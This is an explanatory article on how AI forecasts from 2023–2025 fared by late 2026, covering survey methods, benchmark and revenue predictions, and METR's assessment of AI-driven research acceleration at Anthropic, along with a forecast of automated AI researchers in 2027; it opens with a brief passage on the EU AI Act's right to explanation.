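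It is less clear how many people can already use the right. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a company could argue that no credit-scoring system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. Under another provision, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would also exempt them from Article 86 unless such a change occurs. SRD Rechtsanwälte, a German law firm, writes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the exemption is from the "high-risk obligations", but this doesn't settle whether they include the duty to explain. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 regardless of design changes.

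For now, the GDPR gives a customer in CK's position the firmer claim, but the European Commission has proposed amending that law too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that negotiations were still under way when the AI Act amendments took effect in July.

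## Forecasts made in 2023–2025 and how they turned out

By late 2026, enough forecasts from 2023–2025 had reached their target dates to compare them with what happened. Forecasters generally underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks and how much money it would bring in, while company leaders tended to promise too much too soon. Most forecasters correctly expected AI not to have a large effect yet on employment or on gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces.

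### How to score a forecast

A forecast that people can check needs a defined event, a deadline, a probability and a resolution rule, which states what evidence will settle the question. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, reports that he once gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score,

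B = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. If AI solves one of the problems in time, Todd's score is (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. Someone who had said 50% would score 0.25 whatever happened.

One bad score proves little, because events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 7% chance to each of 100 events, and seven occur. Those seven forecasts score about 0.86 each and the other 93 about 0.005, for an average of 0.065. Someone who said 50% every time would average 0.25, which is much worse.

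The score also depends on the resolution rule. Todd calls his forecast "woefully off" because he counts OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, though he notes that nobody has formally validated it. A much better-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed in November. If a correct proof is enough, the event has almost certainly happened and Todd scores 0.86. If the Clay Mathematics Institute must award its prize, neither proof can qualify by December 2027 because the institute has a two-year waiting period, and Todd would score about 0.005. If AI must do the work alone, the Riemann proof might not count because a human mathematician chose the approach.

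In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer she thought the prediction had failed, but in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) she wrote that whether it had was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

A precise rule can also exclude an event that looks like the one people had in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts, had asked when a government would restrict the release of an AI model. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

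### Why similar questions produce different dates

The best-known survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run it four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results from October 2023, when 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues took part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, assuming that science continues without major disruption. On a separate question about when machines would be able to do every occupation, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

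An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year difference, because both questions were about feasibility. People asked about tasks may think of typical ones, while people asked about occupations may think of the job hardest to automate. The date for occupations is also based on fewer answers (774, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

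Forecasts also depend on how a question asks for a probability. AI Impacts asked some participants how likely an event was by a given year, asked others in what year it would reach a given probability, and combined the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* also combines the tasks and occupations questions. It recommends reporting a range instead of one median, and gives a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A reader who saw only the headline date of 2047 would think that researchers expected full automation much sooner.

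AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of automating all occupations by 2098, so the gap had narrowed but was still 56 years. The date for high-level machine intelligence had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

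The respondents had not yet seen DeepSeek-R1 or any later model. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, including more of them would make the forecast dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers attract people who are optimistic about their field.

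### What the date 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. It also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and members of the public. Its survey of April and May 2026 used a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

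The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does not give the full sample size, but 264 experts and superforecasters completed both this survey and the first one in 2025.

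Reports that experts expect AGI by 2050 omit that this date assumes AGI will happen at some point. With an 80% chance of that, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional values for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), which puts the date around 2057. This estimate is approximate, because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

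The panel's date is also later than AI Impacts' 2042, although AI Impacts' definition is stricter in that it includes physical tasks and requires the machines to be cheaper than people. The panel has economists and policy experts as well as AI researchers, and its question requires most of them to agree that AGI has arrived, which could take years. The two dates therefore can't show whether experts became more or less confident between 2024 and 2026.

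### Benchmarks and revenue

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to grade. The table combines those in Todd's review and the institute's report with forecasts from an AI Digest survey, which asked people at the start of 2025 to predict benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the survey's results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
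|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
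| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |

OSWorld tests whether an AI can operate ordinary computer programs, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competition-style programming problems. Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast was even less accurate than his.

The two FrontierMath forecasts seem to conflict, since the people who answered AI Digest early in 2025 were almost exactly right, while Todd, who joined the institute's panel that August, predicted a lower score for a year later. The two groups may have been given different figures for the best score so far. The figure given certainly affected the forecasts for another AI Digest question, about Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks. The median forecast was about 20 percentage points too low. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared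 So Far* explains that the survey listed the best existing score as 35% because its organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. That 10-point gap may account for up to half of the error.

Todd's 94% also differs from the 97.6% that GPT-6 Astra scored on FrontierMath in the same month. The higher figure is for Tier 4 alone, which has only 43 problems after corrections, so each one is worth 2.3 points. Todd's figure is probably for the larger set of easier problems, since his 40% for the end of 2025 is close to the result on AI Digest's question. Part of the rise since 2025 may come from Epoch AI's corrections to the answer key, because a model that solves a problem correctly still loses the point if the official answer is wrong. But the corrections can't account for most of a rise from 40% to 94%.

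The time-horizon forecast is still open until the end of December. When the institute began its survey on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Todd dates this to April, and Naam gives a higher figure of about four hours.) The median forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's original long-run trend. A doubling time of four months, closer to the recent trend, would have given about 6.4 hours, near Todd's prediction of 6.

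He gives a similar explanation for his own errors. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or the older trend would return, so he often chose a number about halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. He also made the mistake of expecting percentage scores to rise by a fixed number of points. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, adding two points per period gives 10% after three more periods, while doubling each period gives 32%. Assuming that scores will double is much more accurate for a benchmark where they have only begun to rise, but it eventually fails too because scores can't exceed 100%.

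Revenue also grew faster than people expected. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than revenue over the past year. The forecasts and results both use this measure, so the comparison is fair. Todd, by contrast, may have been too optimistic, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026.

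The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Todd reports that the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the institute's panel gave an 81% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict such a result so soon. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy".

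### Forecasts that were too fast

Some of the most widely reported forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that by "2026 or 2027" there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also cites Elon Musk's late-2024 forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

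AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, lists Musk's forecast as missed, along with Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, which was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to be extreme, so five of them can't establish how accurate company leaders are in general.

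These forecasts are also hard to grade fairly. Altman's has no clear resolution rule, so a company that used a coding agent in 2025 could say that the agent had joined its workforce. Amodei's Davos forecast is more definite, but "almost all things" could include cooking and plumbing, and the words "or 2027" mean that it can't fail until the end of next year. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, wrote that one or more AI companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, and he could be right even if the claim is wrong. OpenAI's president came close to such a claim at the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

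Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. The same ratio would put the systems Amodei described at Davos between the end of 2026 and the start of 2034. But Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts, and nobody has tested it over such a long period. A reader of his original 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, objected to relying on company heads at all, because they have strong financial reasons to make AGI sound close.

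*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario of rapid automation, is more useful to grade because its predictions have numbers and dates. The AI Futures Project (2026), which produced the scenario, estimated on 12 February 2026 that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, 12 months of predicted progress would take about 18 months. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) lists two of the misses. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June, which happened in October.

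The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project attributes this error to the fact that METR had not yet published its study showing that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. By the end of 2025, it thought the real speed-up had reached roughly the level the scenario had assumed for the start of the year.

The same scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion. Todd cites a later estimate by the project that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which would make the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates for AGI were later than the scenario's.

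### Do forecasters underestimate AI in general?

Todd's title suggests that they do, and on benchmarks and revenue his evidence is strong. But he was grading himself and choosing which forecasts to discuss. He describes the numbers in his original article as trend estimates and not formal forecasts, and judges about three of them to have been on track and three or four too low. Of the five formal forecasts he counts, three were within his stated range and two were far too low. If these were 80% ranges and the five errors were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have at least two misses

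1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 26%

of the time. The errors were not independent either. The same models sit FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and similar training improved them at both, so two low forecasts may reflect a single mistake about the overall trend.

Other records are more mixed. The AI Digest survey was right about FrontierMath and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were slightly too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Her time-horizon forecast for 2026 was too low. The annual *State of AI Report* ends with about ten predictions for the following year. By its own count, 33 of the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Such hit rates are hard to interpret without probabilities, because a forecaster can raise them by making safer predictions.

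Older forecasts were not consistently too cautious. In AI Impacts' first survey, 352 researchers estimated in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged the overall pace they had predicted "just right". By then AI could write school essays but still could not fold laundry. An analysis from the funder Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a prize tournament on the website Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks, overestimated growth in computing power and scientific publications, and overestimated economic indicators by a smaller margin. Its author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

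Whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate AI therefore seems to depend on what they are predicting. Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who said AI would improve very quickly have been right, but that the economic growth and job losses many expected to follow have not appeared. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviews did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. That judgement is about the whole economy, so it could be true even if some groups of workers had already lost their jobs to AI.

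AI companies' revenue can grow fast while their effect on the economy stays small, because they started from a very low base. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in revenue is about a third of 1% of it, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. Revenue doesn't measure the full benefit to customers, but companies need time to reorganise their work before a better model makes them much more productive.

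The forecasts about GDP and jobs have been correct so far, but this is weak evidence that the same forecasters would recognise a large change before it came. National employment and output rarely change dramatically in two years, so someone who knew nothing about AI and predicted no change would have scored just as well on these questions, though very badly on FrontierMath.

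## The November 2026 forecast that AI researchers will be automated in 2027

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. The biggest single reason given in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) was a report that METR had published five days earlier. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the work. The forecast goes well beyond that finding, because people were still directing the research METR examined.

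### What METR measured

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and also interviewed about 15 members of staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

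The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit the equation

ln[P/(1 − P)] = a(C − D),

where P is the model's score on the benchmark and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can then compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026, even if the tests that challenged the older model are trivial for the newer one, as long as other models have taken both sets of tests.

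METR estimates that the index for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that haven't been released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that, based on the released models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. A single jump would be weak evidence that progress will be rapid in 2027.

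The confidence interval covers statistical noise in one way of analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its trend is the better guide.

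METR judges overall that Anthropic's pace has about doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It limits this judgement to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions there may be no such acceleration on "messy" tasks.

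### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% therefore applies to autumn 2026, as does METR's judgement that the pace has about doubled. The figure of 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025.

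Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

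Suppose researchers' own work takes up half the time in a project, and waiting for experiments to run takes up the other half. If AI makes the work 12 times as fast, the project goes

1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. If the staff exaggerated and AI only makes their work three times as fast, the answer is 1.5. The polls fit METR's estimate, but they would also fit a considerably lower one. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and pointed to its own research showing how badly people judge such effects.

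In interviews, the staff told METR that AI helped them mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### Evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster too.

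The newsletter thezvi interprets METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the evidence removed from the public version has several plausible interpretations, and members of its team disagreed about the conclusions. Outsiders therefore can't treat the removed evidence as support for either side.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial reason to appear to be progressing quickly. But its earlier public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that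 the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for how much AI speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed by the time of the November report.

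McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

### From a 1.7-fold speed-up to a superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company has a SAR when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. It could meet this definition and still find its human researchers useful, because the definition doesn't compare AI alone with people and AI working together.

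The argument first combines METR's two estimates. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is much more impressive than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the earlier example, where half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, the staff would have to work 5.7 times as fast for the project to go 1.7 times as fast.

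This figure is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

They then project forward in several ways:

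| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste at a steady rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
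| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

"Research taste" means skill at judging which experiments are worth running. The first row has two dates because the result changes when the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

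Most of these methods give a date of 2027, but they aren't independent. They rely heavily on data from Anthropic, or on METR's interpretation of that data, so an error in either would affect several rows.

After weighing the results, every author thinks a superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, a large change from earlier forecasts. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave medians for an easier milestone, the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The group published the November forecast quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It warned that the modelling could contain mistakes,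 but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### How faster research could feed on itself

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. Suppose one unit of progress is the amount Anthropic used to make in 12 months, and each unit doubles the speed-up that AI provides. With a speed-up of 1.7, the next unit takes 12/1.7 ≈ 7.1 months. The speed-up is then 3.4, so the following unit takes 3.5 months, and the one after that takes 1.8 months.

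Research may also get harder as the easy ideas run out. If each unit needs d times as much research as the one before, the time per unit follows

tₙ₊₁ = tₙ × d/2.

The next three units would take the following times:

| Growth in difficulty (d) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7.1 months | 3.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 1.5 | 7.1 months | 5.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 2 | 7.1 months | 7.1 months | 7.1 months |
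| 3 | 7.1 months | 10.6 months | 15.9 months |

All four cases begin with the same speed-up of 1.7, so that figure alone can't show whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or slow down. That depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the research gets harder. Economists have begun to study this formally. In July, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

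The AI Futures Model includes this feedback. It simulates many futures with different assumptions, and the forecasters kept only the runs that match METR's finding. The median date in those runs is February 2027, earlier than any of the simpler methods gives. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later. Most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May, so they were growing faster than the evidence suggests.

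Limiting the model to these runs makes the result depend heavily on the figure of 1.7, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a much smaller acceleration. Suppose someone trusted the August model and started with a 4% chance that the speed-up was really this large. Suppose also that METR had a 60% chance of reporting a doubling if it was, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. After METR's report, the probability should be

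(0.04 × 0.6)/(0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

The report would have made a large speed-up five times as likely, but an overestimate by METR would still have been the more likely explanation. The authors instead concluded that their August model was wrong. That is reasonable if they trust METR's inside access more than their own model, but readers who trust METR's estimate less have less reason to change their forecasts.

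### What the time-horizon trend implies

METR's time horizon offers a check that doesn't rely on Anthropic's index. In May 2026 the longest 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and getting from 16 to 2,000 takes

log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7

doublings. The 80% horizon was only about 3.1 hours, so it needs about 9.3 doublings to reach the same length. This higher standard is relevant because Kokotajlo's median estimate in April was that the software-engineering milestone would take an 80% horizon of one year. He had previously put the requirement at three years.

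The date depends mainly on which doubling time continues. These are the results for the three rates in common use, counting from May 2026:

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours | 80% horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 20 months: January 2028 | 27 months: August 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months: September 2028 | 37 months: June 2029 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 45 months: February 2030 | 60 months: May 2031 |

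Even the fastest of these steady trends gives a date just after the end of 2027. But the true 50% horizon in May may have been longer than 16 hours. If it was 32 hours, the dates in that column would be one doubling earlier, and the earliest would be October 2027. Accelerating progress would also bring the dates forward. If the first doubling took 89 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take 15 months and end in August 2027.

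*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the GreaterWrong site, calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year and expects this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been putting a rapidly growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning. A developer that raises this share from 1% to 50% increases it 50-fold, but can then at most double it. METR, however, saw no sign at Anthropic that limits on computing power, data or algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

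A 2,000-hour horizon is also only a rough measure of whether an AI is a superhuman researcher. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so an AI could finish a year-long programming project and still be unable to choose a worthwhile research question. An AI might instead become a better researcher than any person without matching people on every kind of year-long project, because a company can divide much of its research into shorter tasks.

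### Real work, judgement and computing power

Critics can reasonably object that AI does much better on tests than in everyday work. Naam's workplace data gave 80% horizons of minutes, while benchmark estimates gave hours. This objection applies less to METR's new finding, which is about how quickly Anthropic's models improved, not how many tasks its agents completed. But the index used to measure that improvement is itself based on benchmarks. If Anthropic's researchers and their AI assistants have become especially good at raising scores on gradable tasks, the index could rise twice as fast without the models becoming useful twice as fast. METR thinks the error could also go the other way. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR says the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

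Research judgement is a harder problem for the forecast. The runs that produce the February 2027 date typically assume that AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The Princeton trial that summer suggests this assumption is too generous, since Claude agents gave up on promising ideas after weak tests and the original authors rejected both papers. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better, and agents at an AI company may work on narrower questions than those in the trial. But McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions, also says that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

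Many parts of AI research give quick and clear results, which should help developers train this kind of judgement. A researcher can test a change to a training method on a small model and find out within hours or days whether the model learns faster. A developer could collect thousands of such tests and train an AI to predict which changes will work. Predicting which small results will hold for the largest models is harder, because training those models is so expensive that there are few examples to learn from.

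Computing power could become the bottleneck even if AI's judgement improves. When waiting for experiments takes half of a project's time, infinitely fast researchers can at most double the project's speed. Better researchers can partly get around this by choosing more informative experiments or designing smaller ones. If better choices halve the number of experiments a project needs, the maximum speedup rises from twofold to fourfold. The forecast therefore relies more on AI choosing experiments well than on it writing code quickly.

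The evidence also comes mostly from one company, Anthropic. The forecast could come true at a single company, so data from a leading developer are more relevant than an industry average. Still, as METR itself suggests, some of Anthropic's recent acceleration may be a recovery from unusually slow progress between 2023 and 2025. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation. Comparable access to OpenAI or Google DeepMind would help settle this, because a recovery at Anthropic wouldn't cause the same acceleration at its rivals.

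### Automating research and automating everything else

A system could be better than any human AI researcher and still be bad at running a café. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for broader ability, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI is much closer to what most people mean by human-level AI, though it leaves out physical work. The authors' estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

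The forecast puts the two milestones close together because automated researchers could work on AI's remaining weaknesses, for example by developing a method for continual learning or building better graders for legal advice. Some weaknesses may take longer to fix, however many researchers work on them. An AI that has to learn whether its decisions help a shop over a full year may need to wait a year to find out, unless it can learn the same lesson from existing records or a good simulation.

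The forecast also doesn't directly contradict the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 for AGI. That median is for a commercially available system that covers every mainly non-physical occupation and that most of the institute's panel accepts as AGI. An automated researcher inside one company could exist for some time without meeting any of those conditions. But if TED-AI arrived before 2028, the panel's median would almost certainly be much too late.

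### What would count as evidence in 2027

Because the definition concerns what a company would prefer, a superhuman researcher could arrive without any public event to mark it. These observations would help to show whether the forecast is on course:

| Observation | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | Faster than twice the old rate | Close to the rate before October 2025 |
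| METR's 50% horizon in May 2027 | More than 275 hours, which is ahead of an 89-day doubling time | Less than 128 hours, which is behind a four-month doubling time |
| Agents given unpublished research questions | The original authors accept several papers without human help | The agents still abandon good ideas early |
| Agents' work inside AI companies | They complete projects lasting weeks and choose useful new ones | They still need people to set priorities and rescue long tasks |
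| Demand for human researchers | Companies stop recruiting them for research itself | Companies keep competing for them |

METR may not have enough long tasks to measure a horizon of 275 hours. Recruitment is an ambiguous signal too, because a company might keep hiring people to supervise its AI researchers.

If Anthropic's index kept growing at exactly twice the old rate, that would be evidence against strong feedback, but a superhuman researcher could still arrive in late 2027. The simplest research-taste extrapolation, which assumes no further acceleration, gives a date of July or September. The AI Futures Model's February date can be tested sooner. If AI in mid-2027 still needs people to decide which results matter, the progress that model forecasts will look much too fast, but the forecasts for the end of the year could still be right.

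Outsiders should have somewhat better evidence by then. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had a level of access to Anthropic's systems similar to that of its own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This arrangement is separate from the one behind the November report. Cunningham and his colleague Nate Rush have also checked whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms are accelerating, using public records that they can study without any company's permission.

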